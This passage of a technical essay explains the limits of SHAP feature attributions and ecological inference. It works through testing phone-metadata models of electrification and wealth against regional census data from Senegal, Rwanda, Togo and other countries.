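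Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" of this kind before interpreting the real model. For Senegal, an analyst could shuffle the electrification rates among communes and add an artificial feature that reveals each commune's new rate. The test should use whole communes left out of training, where good predictions could come only from the artificial feature. In communes used for training, the forest could also predict the new rate from other features that identify the commune.

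### The impossibility theorems

An applicant who sees a positive attribution for top-ups may conclude that topping up more often would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference is unsafe for any method that is complete and linear. A complete method has the sum property. A method is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. LIME lacks the sum property, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

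In a model with one feature, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction. If an applicant who tops up 10 times a month has a score of 50 and the average is 46, the attribution is +4. The model's predictions could be rising, falling or flat around 10 top-ups, as long as its predictions for other people keep the average at 46. Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to any number of features, showing that any attribution can occur with any behaviour near the applicant if the model is flexible enough.

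Their phrase "no better than random guessing" has a precise meaning. Imagine a rule that looks only at the attribution and answers "rising" or "falling". Take its success rate on the rising model where it does worst, and do the same for falling models. A rule that ignores the attribution and answers "rising" 70% of the time scores 70% and 30%. The theorem states that for every rule,

$$\text{worst success rate on rising models} + \text{worst success rate on falling models} \le 100\%.$$

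This limits what someone can infer about small changes from an attribution without knowing what kind of model produced it. Someone who knows that the model is linear can infer more, because an attribution of +4 for a subscriber 8 calls above the average then implies half a point per call. This limit doesn't mean that SHAP is miscalculated or that half of all attributions have the wrong sign.

The theorem requires a flexible model, such as a neural network, and a baseline that includes cases some distance from the applicant. As stated, it doesn't cover random forests, whose predictions change in steps, but the example with top-ups works just as well for them.

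Worst cases may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether increasing a feature by up to 10% of its range would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether such changes would make the output vary more than it did in 80% of comparison cases. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

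SHAP compares a case with the whole population, so it was arguably never meant to answer these questions, but people use it to answer them anyway. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on its survival measure. More accurate calculation would not prevent such errors. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples of models whose exact SHAP values are misleading about which features are relevant.

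Direct queries escape the theorem. The gradient gives the right answer for a small enough change if the model is smooth at that point. For larger changes, the analyst can run the model at several values. Suppose the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. If the analyst tries $n$ random values within a range $\delta$, the probability of detecting a feature that can change the output by $\varepsilon$ is at least

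$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n.$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features require about 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%.

Checking the effect of a single feature in a random forest is easier still, because with the other features fixed, the prediction can change only at the thresholds in the trees. One run between each pair of neighbouring thresholds therefore shows exactly how the prediction depends on that feature. To tell an applicant whether more top-ups would raise the score, the operator should run the model with more top-ups.

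Even a correct attribution describes only one model. Incoming and outgoing texts probably rise and fall together, so one forest could rely on incoming texts and another, equally accurate, on outgoing texts. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. SHAP may describe both forests correctly and still rank the text features differently, so their order in the Senegal study might change if the model were retrained.

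### Averaged SHAP values

Researchers often rank features by averaging SHAP values over many units. The result depends on whether they average the signed values or the absolute ones. Suppose two subscribers in a district make 20 and 4 calls abroad. If the model adds half a point per call and the national average is 12 calls, their attributions are +4 and −4. The signed average is 0, while the average absolute value is 4.

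The absolute average measures how much the feature moves individual predictions, and the signed average measures how far it moves the district's average prediction. Only the signed averages keep the sum property, so they are the ones to compare with regional truth. Over the whole country, however, the signed average in a linear model is zero for every feature, even an important one. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) reports that SHAP-type attributions were also centred on zero in simulations with neural networks.

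Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) showed in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that a feature can have a SHAP value of exactly zero for every real unit and still affect those units' predictions. A tiny average absolute SHAP value is therefore not a safe reason to drop a feature, at least for the marginal version of SHAP.

A small invented model has this property. It has two features, each of which can be 1, 2 or 3, and the table gives its predictions. Only the four combinations marked "real" occur in the data, and they are equally common.

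| | Second feature = 1 | Second feature = 2 | Second feature = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature = 1 | 45 (real) | 85 | 85 |
| First feature = 2 | 55 (real) | 55 (real) | 55 |
| First feature = 3 | 85 | 45 | 45 (real) |

Among real units whose second feature is 1, the prediction is 45 or 55 depending on the first feature. Yet the first feature's SHAP value is zero for the unit with the prediction 45 in the top row. The average prediction over real units is 50. Given only the first feature, the expected prediction is $\tfrac12\times45+\tfrac14\times85+\tfrac14\times85=65$, so revealing this feature first adds 15. Given only the second feature, the expected prediction is 60, so revealing the first feature last lowers the prediction by 15, to 45. The SHAP value is the average of these two changes. The same cancellation happens for the other three real units, and it depends on predictions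 for feature combinations that never occur.

The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing SHAP, and average the absolute SHAP values over the shuffled rows. Shuffling produces all nine combinations, and the first feature's average becomes 7.5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination that shuffling can produce, the model doesn't depend on that feature for any of them, including the real ones. They proved a similar guarantee for KernelSHAP, the most popular way of approximating SHAP values, and it holds even if the approximation is poor.

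The guarantee is weaker when values are small but not zero. If predictions lie between 0 and 1 and a feature's average absolute value is $a$, some function that ignores the feature has a mean squared difference from the model of less than $d^2a$, where $d$ is the number of features. With the Senegal model's 18 features, an average of 0.001 ensures only that the root-mean-square difference is below $\sqrt{324\times0.001}\approx0.57$, more than half the scale. With the roughly 2,000 features used in Togo, $d^2$ is about four million. The difference is also averaged over the shuffled data, in which realistic combinations of feature values may be rare.

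A large value after shuffling does not show that a feature matters for real units, since unrealistic combinations of feature values may have caused it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues themselves say there are better methods for choosing which features to drop.

### How the features are coded

Analysts often group ages into bands or merge small categories before they fit or explain a model. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested how this affects explanations of models that predict whether a person in Virginia earns more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature. When the researchers grouped ages into 12 bands and replaced each age with the median of its band, age fell to fifth, although the model was the same. Across the dataset, grouping changed age's rank by as much as 20 places.

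In some experiments, they retrained the model on the grouped ages. The new model had less information about age, so each set of attributions could be correct for its own model. In others, they kept the model and changed only the inputs to SHAP, which then explained predictions for slightly different people. If a band replaces a subscriber's 20 calls abroad with 15 and the average remains 12, the attribution falls from +4 to +1.5, which is correct for someone who makes 15 calls but not for this subscriber.

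A company could exploit this to hide its use of a protected characteristic. Hwang and colleagues searched for age bands that made age look as unimportant as possible. The resulting explanations still implied the model's original yes/no prediction for at least 88% of people. In a model of public health insurance, merging white and Black people into one category reduced the apparent importance of race to nearly zero.

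An attribution also depends on how many features describe the same thing. In the Senegal model, the importance of texting is spread over six features. Hwang and colleagues add up the SHAP values of all the columns that encode race, and an analyst could do the same for the six texting features. The total isn't always what SHAP would give if it treated them as one feature, but it depends less on how the analyst divided them.

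### National and regional baselines

A baseline is what a prediction is compared with. In Koenen and Wright's example, a feature averages 2 and has a coefficient of 1, so its average contribution is 2 when the baseline is zero and 0 when the baseline is the feature's average. They conclude that much of the apparent disagreement between attribution methods comes from their different baselines.

For a cell tower, the natural choices are the average over the whole country and the average over the tower's own region. In a linear model with coefficient $b$, the attributions are related by

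$$\underbrace{b(x_{ig}-\bar x)}_{\text{national baseline}}=\underbrace{b(x_{ig}-\bar x_g)}_{\text{regional baseline}}+\,b(\bar x_g-\bar x).$$

Suppose a tower in Dakar carries 9,000 texts a day, while the average tower carries 3,000 in Senegal as a whole and 10,000 in Dakar. If each extra 1,000 texts raises the predicted electrification rate by 5 points, texting has an attribution of +30 points when the baseline is the national average and −5 points when it is the Dakar average.

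The national baseline suits an official who asks why this tower's predicted rate is high for the country. The regional baseline suits an official choosing between towers in Dakar. With the regional baseline, each tower's attributions add up to its prediction minus Dakar's average prediction. These totals average zero across Dakar, so the regional baseline can't explain why Dakar differs from other regions.

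In a nonlinear model, a national baseline also lets distant units affect an explanation. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, simulated three groups of patients and then changed the relationship between features and outcome in one group only. The SHAP values of a patient in another group changed, and one turned from positive to negative, although the relationship near that patient stayed the same. This happened even when they replaced the trained network with the exact formula.

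Gajewski and colleagues consider this a flaw in SHAP. It also results from comparing the patient with everyone, including the group that changed. Their alternative varies features only near the case being explained and measures how much fixing each one reduces the variance of the predictions. This keeps distant groups out of the explanation, but a reduction in variance doesn't show whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction. For a phone model, a regional baseline would remove most of the influence of other regions and keep the sign of each attribution.

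Changing the baseline doesn't change what the model has learned. For the model fitted to regional averages in the three-region example, using a regional baseline lowers the attribution for the unit with $x=1$ from +3 to +1. Both attributions describe the model correctly, but the unit's true outcome is 2 points below its region's average.

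## Testing attributions against regional truth

For many phone models, regional truth is the only outcome data available to compare with the attributions. The comparison relies on SHAP's sum property.

### Only the total

Averaging the sum property over the units of region $g$ gives

$$\bar f_g=\phi_0+\sum_{j=1}^{d}\bar\phi_{gj},$$

where $\bar f_g$ is the average prediction in the region, $\phi_0$ the baseline and $\bar\phi_{gj}$ the average attribution of feature $j$. The analyst can compare $\bar f_g$ with the regional truth $\bar Y_g$.

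Suppose the average predicted electrification rate is 50% in the whole country and 62% in one district, where the average attribution is +9 points for texting and +3 for calls. If the census also gives 62% for the district, the total of +12 is right. But the total would also be right if texting had 0 and calls +12, or if texting had +30 and calls −18, so the census figure can't be used to choose between these splits.

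Such alternatives occur in practice, because the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP can split the same total differently. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) reports that the most commonly used software computes the marginal version. A comparison with regional truth would give both versions the same result.

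The comparison also cannot detect any change to the predictions that averages to zero in each region. In the earlier example with three regions, the model fitted to regional averages predicts $10-x$, while the true outcome is $10+2x-3\bar x_g$. The difference is $3(x-\bar x_g)$, which averages to zero in every region, so the wrong model matches regional truth as well as the right one does.

A mismatch is more informative than a match because, if the model and the regional truth cover the same people, it shows that the predictions are wrong on average. A census rate includes people without phones, so it can differ from a correct average for phone subscribers.

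Han argues that the guarantees of Shapley values make SHAP faithful enough for screening areas, even if it is too unreliable for high-stakes decisions about individuals. These guarantees still hold after averaging, but they concern how the attributions relate to the model, so they don't ensure that the split among features is true of the areas.

### The attribution regression

Comparing totals can show that a model overestimates electrification in the east, but not which feature is responsible. To investigate this, the analyst can regress regional truth on the average attributions:

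$$\bar Y_g=c_0+\sum_{j=1}^{d}c_j\,\bar\phi_{gj}+e_g.$$

A coefficient of 1 means that differences in the feature's average attribution match the differences in rates between regions, once the other features are accounted for. Suppose texting has an average attribution of +10 points in one district and +4 in another, and the other features contribute equally in both. With $c_j=1$, the first district's expected rate is 6 points higher, as the attributions imply. With $c_j=0.5$, it is 3 points higher, so the model overstates what texting contributes to the difference. A negative coefficient means that the attributions imply a difference in the wrong direction.

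These coefficients depend on the model's regional errors. Let $r_g=\bar Y_g-\bar f_g$. Substituting the sum property gives

$$\bar Y_g=\phi_0+\sum_{j=1}^{d}1\cdot\bar\phi_{gj}+r_g.$$

Because least squares is linear in the outcome, $c_j$ equals 1 plus the coefficient that feature $j$ would get in a regression of the errors $r_g$ on the average attributions. If the errors are zero everywhere, every $c_j$ is 1, provided the average attributions vary independently enough for the regression to have a unique solution.

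This holds however the attributions divide the total. A faulty attribution method might take a random amount of credit from texting and give it to the last digit of the phone number. If the model matches every region, both will still score 1. The regression can therefore help locate the source of a regional error, but it can't show that the credit is divided correctly.

### Published relatives

This regression follows from the sum property and is not an established method. Five searches of a preprint archive found no published version that uses regional averages. They did not cover journals or other databases, so one may exist.

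The most similar method is Shapley regression. *Parametric inference with universal function approximators* (Joseph, 2019) proposed regressing each observation's outcome on its Shapley values, using data kept out of training. A coefficient near 1 means the model has learned fully from a feature, and one near 0 means the feature's attributions are noise. *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (2025) uses this method to study inflation.

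*shap-select* (Kraev, Koseoglu and colleagues, 2024) uses much the same regression to choose features. It drops features with negative or statistically insignificant coefficients, since removing a feature with a negative coefficient should bring the predictions closer to the outcome on average. In a test on 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent, it kept 6 of 30 features. The model's F1 score, which balances missed frauds against false alarms, rose slightly from 0.859 to 0.870.

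Both methods need an outcome for every observation. Applying them to regions treats each region as one observation, so the coefficients describe regions.

Two attribution methods for geographical data use other standards of comparison. *GeoShapley* (2023) tests its attributions on simulated data with a known formula. *Geo-SMILE* (2026) uses the judgements of experts, who selected ten important predictors and 58 of 168 small census areas in the English city of Hull. Agreement with experts is informative, but experts who know only regional patterns could make the same mistake as the model.

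### Linear models and Goodman's regression

For a linear model with coefficients $b_j$, the average marginal SHAP value in a region is

$$\bar\phi_{gj}=b_j(\bar x_{gj}-\bar x_j).$$

The attribution regression is then Goodman's regression of regional outcomes on regional averages, with rescaled inputs. Subtracting the constant $\bar x_j$ affects only the intercept. Multiplying an input by $b_j$ divides its coefficient by $b_j$, so

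$$c_j=\frac{b^B_j}{b_j},$$

where $b^B_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ when the analyst regresses regional truth on the regional averages of all the features. A linear model scores 1 on a feature when its coefficient equals the between-region coefficient. (If $b_j$ is zero, the attributions are all zero and the score is undefined.)

The regression therefore inherits the ecological bias of Goodman's method. With one feature, a within-region slope of $\beta$ and a contextual difference of $\gamma$, the between-region slope is $\beta+\gamma$. A model with the correct within-region slope then scores

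$$c=\frac{\beta+\gamma}{\beta}=1+\frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

which is 1 only if $\gamma=0$. In that case a score of 1 would be good evidence about individuals. But regional data can't establish that $\gamma$ is zero.

Correcting a linear model's attributions by multiplying them by their scores discards whatever the model had learned about individuals. It replaces $b_j$ with $b_j\times b^B_j/b_j=b^B_j$, so the corrected attributions are those of Goodman's regression.

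Nonlinear models allow slightly more testing against regional truth. If a model adds up a separate function $h_j$ of each feature, the average attribution in a region is the average of $h_j(x_{ij})$ minus a constant, so it depends on the feature's spread as well as its average. Suppose the model uses $x^2$. A region with values 1 and 3 has an average $x^2$ of 5, while a region with two values of 2 has an average of 4, although average $x$ is 2 in both. If context affects outcomes only through average $x$, a difference between these regions' outcomes must come from the units' own values. The phone records show the spread, so the analyst can use such comparisons. But inequality within a region may itself affect outcomes, and then the comparison fails.

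### Four models, three regions

In the three-region example, the regions have average $x$ values of 2, 4 and 6 and average outcomes of 8, 6 and 4, respectively. The slope of the outcome on $x$ is 2 within each region and −1 between regions. The table compares four linear models, each with an average prediction of 6.

| Model | Average prediction in A, B and C | Coefficient for $x$ in the attribution regression | Order of neighbours |
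|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 2 | 2, 6, 10 | −0.5 | Right in every region |
| Slope −1, fitted to regional averages | 8, 6, 4 | 1 | Wrong in every region |
| Slope −8/11, trained by label assignment | 7.5, 6, 4.5 | 1.375 | Wrong in every region |
| True model, with $x$ and its regional average | 8, 6, 4 | Not determined | Right in every region |

The first model has the correct within-region slope, and its average attributions for $x$ are −4, 0 and +4. The regional outcomes differ from their average by +2, 0 and −2, so the coefficient is −0.5. Under the rule that Kraev and colleagues use for individual outcomes, a significant coefficient of this kind would lead the analyst to drop $x$, the only information that ranks neighbours correctly.

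The second model passes perfectly. Its attributions are +2, 0 and −2, exactly the differences between the regional outcomes.

Label assignment gives the third model a slope that is too shallow even for describing regions. Its score of 1.375 equals $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda=8/11$ is the share of the variation in $x$ that lies between regions. A linear model with one feature, trained by label assignment, always scores $1/\lambda$ on its own training regions, unless the between-region slope is zero. An analyst could shuffle the outcomes among the three regions, retrain the model and get 1.375 again. A model fitted to the shuffled regional averages would also still score 1. Similarly, Joseph proved that for individual data, a linear model fitted by least squares always gets coefficients of 1 from a Shapley regression on the same data.

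The true model has two sets of attributions. The averages for the unit's own $x$ are −4, 0 and +4, and those for the regional average of $x$ are +6, 0 and −6. To match the outcomes, their coefficients must satisfy

$$-4c_1+6c_2=2.$$

The values $c_1=c_2=1$ solve this equation, but so do $c_1=-0.5$ and $c_2=0$, or $c_1=0$ and $c_2=1/3$. Adding regions that follow the same formula would only repeat the equation. Software may still return an answer. A program that drops the second column as redundant will report −0.5 for $x$, the same failing score as the first model's. One that chooses the smallest coefficients will report about −0.15 and 0.23. Neither answer shows that the model is exactly right.

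Even the best individual-level model that uses only $x$ would fail. Trained on all six individual outcomes, it would learn the pooled slope of −2/11 and score 5.5.

A good model therefore need not score 1. *Monotone Ecological Inference* narrows its bounds by assuming contextual reinforcement. Under this assumption, the pooled slope lies between $\lambda b_B$ and $b_B$, where $b_B$ is the between-region slope, so a one-feature model with the correct pooled slope would score between 1 and $1/\lambda$. If 4% of a feature's variation lies between regions, $\lambda$ is 0.04 and the range runs from 1 to 25. The three-region example violates the assumption, which is why its score of 5.5 falls outside the range from 1 to 1.375.

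### Checks borrowed from small-area estimation

A model can get a perfect score on its training regions even when the outcomes are shuffled, so the analyst should calculate scores only for regions left out of training. Leaving out blocks of neighbouring regions is safer still, because nearby places resemble one another. *Spatial Fairness* (2024) cites a similar approach in models of house prices and rents.

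Joseph suggests rotating the held-out part so that every observation serves once as test data, then taking the median of each coefficient. The medians of the lower and upper limits of the 95% intervals form an interval with only 90% confidence, because splitting the data adds uncertainty. It is better to compare units with the same background sample in every round, because attributions computed against different baselines are not quite comparable.

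Holding out regions protects against overfitting but not against ecological bias. A model fitted to the averages of regions A and B would learn the line $10-x$ and correctly predict 4 for region C, but it would rank the two units in C in the wrong order.

The correction for sampling noise also carries over when regional truth comes from a survey and the analyst compares it with average predictions. In the attribution regression, independent noise in $\bar Y_g$ widens the intervals but doesn't bias the coefficients. Noise in the average attributions does. Suppose an operator computes them from a small sample of subscribers in each district. If the true averages vary between districts with a standard deviation of 5 points and the sampling error is 2.5 points, a true coefficient of 1 shrinks to about

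$$\frac{5^2}{5^2+2.5^2}=0.8.$$

An analyst who ignored this would conclude that the model exaggerates the feature. Using every subscriber's records removes the sampling error. If the analyst uses only a sample, they can divide the coefficient by 0.8 instead. With several features, the correction also has to account for how their errors are related.

Redrawing the borders can expose a problem that held-out regions miss. In the earlier lake example, the same six units form three new regions, and the between-region slope changes from −1 to +1/2. Without retraining any model, the scores become:

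| Model | Original borders | New borders |
|---|---|---|
| Slope 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slope −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Slope −8/11 | 1.375 | −0.69 |

The model that had passed now fails badly. The analyst must keep the model fixed, because refitting it to the new regions would give it a slope of +1/2 and a score of 1 again.

The new borders also help separate the two coefficients for the true model. The model's predictions still match all three regional outcomes, as long as each unit keeps the regional average of $x$ from its original region. The average attributions now satisfy $4c_1-3c_2=1$. Neither this equation nor the earlier one, $-4c_1+6c_2=2$, determines both coefficients alone, but together they give $c_1=c_2=1$.

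This works because the new regions cut across the old ones. Merging regions adds no new information, because the average of a merged region follows from the averages of its parts. If regions A and B merge, their average $x$ is 3 and their average outcome is 7, so the slope between the merged region and region C is still −1. An analyst who only merged communes into larger districts could miss the problem.

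In real data, changing the size of the areas can still show whether a variable's importance depends on it. *Opening practice* (2020) compares two house-price models built from the same data for two sizes of UK census area. Unemployment was the most important variable in both, but the importance of local green space differed greatly. The choice of areas can also affect attribution methods that use borders directly, as Li notes about GLIME, a version of LIME that uses geography to define its neighbourhoods. In the study that introduced GLIME, each local model covered one US state.

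The main obstacle is getting outcomes for areas that overlap without nesting. Such areas are so informative about individuals because one area's total can be subtracted from another's. But the same subtraction can expose a few households, so census offices have reason to avoid publishing these outcomes.

### What bounds and sensitivity analysis add

Bounds can show how much remains uncertain after a successful match. Suppose a commune has four towers that serve equal numbers of people and carry 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 texts a day. If the commune's electrification rate is 50%, the two busiest towers could have rates of 100% and the others 0%, or the reverse. The slope between texts and electrification within the commune could be anything from −40 to +40 points per 1,000 texts. If the commune's rate is 95%, the range is only −6 to +6.

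A model that matches the commune's average and keeps every prediction between 0% and 100% always falls within this range, so the bounds can't be used to reject it. They do show where a match is strong evidence and where it is weak. For example, a match in a commune with a 95% rate leaves little room for error about its towers.

The calculation is possible because the analyst knows the features of every tower. *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (2024) deals with the harder case in which the analyst knows each feature's distribution in every region but not how the features combine. It first bounds the combinations, then how outcomes vary across them. Phone records make the first step unnecessary.

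With an extra assumption, regional data can sometimes contradict a model's within-region effect. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2018) assumes that each group's average outcome changes linearly with the group's share of the region. This leaves one parameter undetermined, as Iversen had found, but rates must stay between 0% and 100%, which limits the parameter's possible values.

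In their example, the outcome rate is 10% in every region, whatever the group's share. In the phone case, this might mean that 10% of people have electricity whether few or many of them use mobile money. If the linear pattern holds for all shares from 0% to 100%, a constant gap between users and non-users in the same region must lie between −10 and +10 percentage points. A constant gap of 20 points would make the rate among non-users negative wherever more than half of people were users, so a model with that gap would be wrong even if its regional averages were right.

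Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 459 datasets with known truth. In the real datasets that met their inclusion rules, the intervals were about 45% narrower than the Duncan–Davis bounds and contained the truth more than 97% of the time. The rules excluded datasets where the new bounds did not overlap the Duncan–Davis bounds, because the linear assumption was probably false for them.

An analyst can also run a sensitivity analysis on the contextual difference $\gamma$. With one feature, the within-region slope is $b_B-\gamma$, where $b_B$ is the between-region slope. The two slopes have opposite signs if $\gamma$ has the same sign as $b_B$ and a larger absolute value. In the three-region example, $b_B$ is −1, so any $\gamma$ below −1 reverses the sign, and the true $\gamma$ is −3.

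An analyst who believes that a measured confounder is missing from the attribution regression can use the "robustness value". *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) defines it as the minimum strength that a confounder, equally associated with both sides, would need to reduce an estimate to zero. In a linear regression, with $q$ equal to the $t$-statistic divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom, it is

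$$RV=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{q^4+4q^2}-q^2\right).$$

Suppose texting has a coefficient of 1, a standard error of 0.2 and 500 degrees of freedom. The $t$-statistic is 5, $q^2$ is 0.05 and the robustness value is 0.20. A confounder would have to explain 20% of the remaining variation in both the regional rates and texting's average attributions to remove the association. Similarity between neighbouring regions can make the standard error too small, which would make the result look more robust than it is.

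A high robustness value supports a link between texting and electrification across regions that isn't due to the confounder in question. It doesn't rule out a contextual effect of texting itself, which would also make the regional slope differ from the individual one.

### A procedure for the Senegal towers

The forest that State and colleagues trained would be a good candidate for these checks, but someone with access to the phone data would have to run them. They say the data are proprietary and cannot be shared beyond the project.

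1. Divide the communes into ten blocks of neighbours. For each block, train the forest without any tower whose area overlaps it.
2. Compute SHAP values for the towers in the held-out block, using the same background towers in every round.
3. Combine the forest's ten class scores into one predicted electrification rate, and combine their attributions in the same way.
4. Average the predictions and attributions over each held-out commune, weighting towers by the number of people they serve there.
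5. Compare the average predictions with the census rates, allowing for sampling error.
6. Add up the attributions for the number of calls, the length of calls and text messages separately, and regress the census rates on these three totals.

The third step relies on the linearity of Shapley values, which Whitehouse and colleagues list among their defining properties. If $p_{ik}$ is the forest's score for class $k$ at tower $i$, and $m_k$ is the midpoint of the class (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%), the predicted rate and its attributions are

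$$f_i=\sum_{k=1}^{10}m_k\,p_{ik},\qquad \phi_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{10}m_k\,\phi_{ijk}.$$

For example, if outgoing texts raise the top class's score by 0.10 and lower the bottom class's by 0.10, the attribution for outgoing texts is $0.10\times95-0.10\times5=+9$ points. Unlike averages for the predicted class, this number shows whether outgoing texts raised or lowered the predicted rate.

The average predictions will probably be too low in cities, because removing top-class towers from the training data made them look rarer than they are. The comparison in step 5 would show this, and the analyst could correct it by giving the remaining top-class towers more weight in training.

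Sampling error should matter less. The census extract covers roughly 2,300 people per commune. If these people live in 250 independently chosen households, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points. If the predictions typically missed the census rates by 10 points, subtracting the sampling variance would lower the typical error only to about 9.5 points. Small communes would need a larger correction.

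Grouping the attributions in step 6 loses some detail, but 18 separate coefficients would be hard to interpret because many of the features rise and fall together. The groups may still be too closely related, since busy towers carry more of every kind of traffic. The analyst should check how much the texting total varies among communes with similar call totals.

A coefficient above 1 for texting would not be surprising, because label assignment shrinks a model's response to its features. A more useful test is to repeat the regression for rural communes alone. If the coefficient for texting were about 1 nationally but close to 0 among rural communes, the forest would mainly be using texting to tell towns from villages. The analyst should also leave out the eastern communes where text data are sparse, in case the forest has learned where records are missing.

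Confounding by general prosperity is a serious concern. Salat and colleagues' indicator of prosperity tracks electrification so closely that it could easily exceed a robustness value of 20% on the outcome side. The result would then depend on how closely the indicator was related to texting. Including the indicator as a covariate would be better than guessing, if enough variation in texting remained.

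Towers and communes are much closer in scale in the countryside, where 708 towers are spread over roughly 430 communes, fewer than two per commune. Where a commune and a tower's area nearly coincide, the census rate is close to a measurement for that tower. The analyst could run Joseph's regression on these towers alone, treating them as units with known outcomes. The result would apply only to rural towers and would still not describe the households around them.

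For the cities, the best additional data would be census rates for areas that cut across the communes. If the statistical office tabulated household answers by tower area, each tower would have its own measured rate. These rates would replace the derived labels and let researchers test whether towers with more texting have higher rates than other towers in the same commune.

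## What outcome data on individual subscribers adds

In some countries, researchers have surveyed several hundred or several thousand subscribers about their wealth and matched the answers to their phone records. An analyst can use these data to check whether the features that raise a subscriber's predicted wealth are associated with greater wealth among people in the same region.

### Linking surveys to phone records

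Researchers can start from the phone records or from a household survey. In *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata*, Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On (2015) started from the records of Rwanda's largest operator. They telephoned a random sample of its subscribers, asked about their housing and possessions, and obtained consent to merge the answers with respondents' call histories. The survey took four weeks and cost $12,000, whereas a typical national household survey costs more than $1 million.

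Researchers who start from a household survey ask each household for a phone number and look it up in the operator's records, and they lose households at each step. In a national survey of Togo, 4,618 of 6,171 households gave a number, and 4,171 of those numbers appeared in the records (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022, *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*). The losses were much larger in northern Afghanistan (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022, *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*). Nearly all households with a phone agreed to the matching, but only 535 of 2,814 households could be matched. Of the rest, 472 had no phone and 1,807 had numbers that were inactive or on other networks.

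Linking also requires an operator to share records for individual subscribers. In *Informing Public Policy with Machine Learning*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues had call data from two Sri Lankan operators, but only as totals and averages for cell towers. Such data can't be used to compare individual subscribers.

### Individuals and districts in Rwanda

Blumenstock and colleagues calculated several thousand features from the records of each of 856 respondents and trained a model to predict an index of wealth. For respondents left out of training, the correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.68.

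They then applied the model to 1.5 million other subscribers, averaged the predictions over Rwanda's 30 districts, and compared the averages with a government survey of 12,792 households. This time the correlation was 0.92 for districts and 0.79 for the survey's 492 clusters, which are about the size of villages.

The district figure can be much higher because averaging thousands of predictions cancels most individual errors. A model can do well across districts without any information about individuals. If it gave every subscriber the true average of their district, its correlation across districts would be 1. Its correlation across individuals would be the square root of the share of wealth variation that lies between districts, or 0.55 if that share is 30%.

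Robinson's formula for correlations shows how the two figures are related. With the predictions in the place of the feature, it becomes

$$r=r_B\,\eta_f\,\eta_Y+r_W\sqrt{1-\eta_f^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2},$$

where $r$ is the correlation across all individuals, $r_B$ the correlation across districts and $r_W$ the correlation within districts. The shares of variance between districts are $\eta_f^2$ for the predictions and $\eta_Y^2$ for wealth.

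If we treat the Rwanda correlations, $r=0.68$ across individuals and $r_B=0.92$ across districts, as coming from the same people and the same wealth index, the correlation within districts, $r_W$, depends on how much of the variation lies between districts. If half of the variation in predictions and 30% of the variation in wealth do, $r_W$ is 0.55, and the model is good at distinguishing people in the same district. If the shares are 90% and 60%, $r_W$ is 0.02. The second pair of shares is extreme, but the two published correlations don't rule it out.

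Blumenstock and colleagues acknowledge that stark differences between urban and rural areas partly explain their regional correlations. But the correlations persisted when they compared only urban clusters or only rural ones.

The contrast was sharper in Togo, where the model's predictions of household consumption had a correlation of 0.46 with the survey across individuals and 0.92 across prefectures. A version that used only the places where each subscriber made calls reached 0.42 across individuals. Squaring the individual-level correlations gives the share of variation in consumption that each version accounted for, which was 18% for location alone and 21% for all the features together.

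### Accuracy in towns, in villages and nationwide

Aiken and colleagues (2026) ran the same analysis in four countries. They trained three kinds of model on each country's linked survey, chose the best and tested it on respondents left out of the training data.

| Country | Respondents | Who they represent | Correlation for an index of household assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 528 | Rural households in one province | 0.20 |
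| Malawi | 5,469 | The five largest cities | 0.42 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 773 | The whole country | 0.44 |
| Togo | 4,345 | The whole country | 0.59 |

The two national samples did best, although one of them had only 773 respondents. To find out why, the researchers repeated the analysis separately for urban and rural respondents in those two countries. The correlations were 0.44 and 0.60 for the full samples, but 0.33 to 0.51 in urban areas and 0.32 to 0.37 in rural areas.

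Part of the national accuracy therefore comes from telling towns from villages. The correlation can be lower among rural people even if the models' errors are no larger there. Suppose the variance of wealth is 100 nationally and a model leaves 64 of it unexplained, which gives a correlation of 0.60. If the variance among rural people is 74 and the model still leaves 64 unexplained, the correlation is $\sqrt{10/74}\approx0.37$. The errors are the same size, but they are larger relative to the differences in wealth among rural people.

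For someone choosing between rural applicants, 0.37 is the more relevant figure. Even that may be too optimistic for applicants from the same district, because a national sample of rural people covers both richer and poorer districts.

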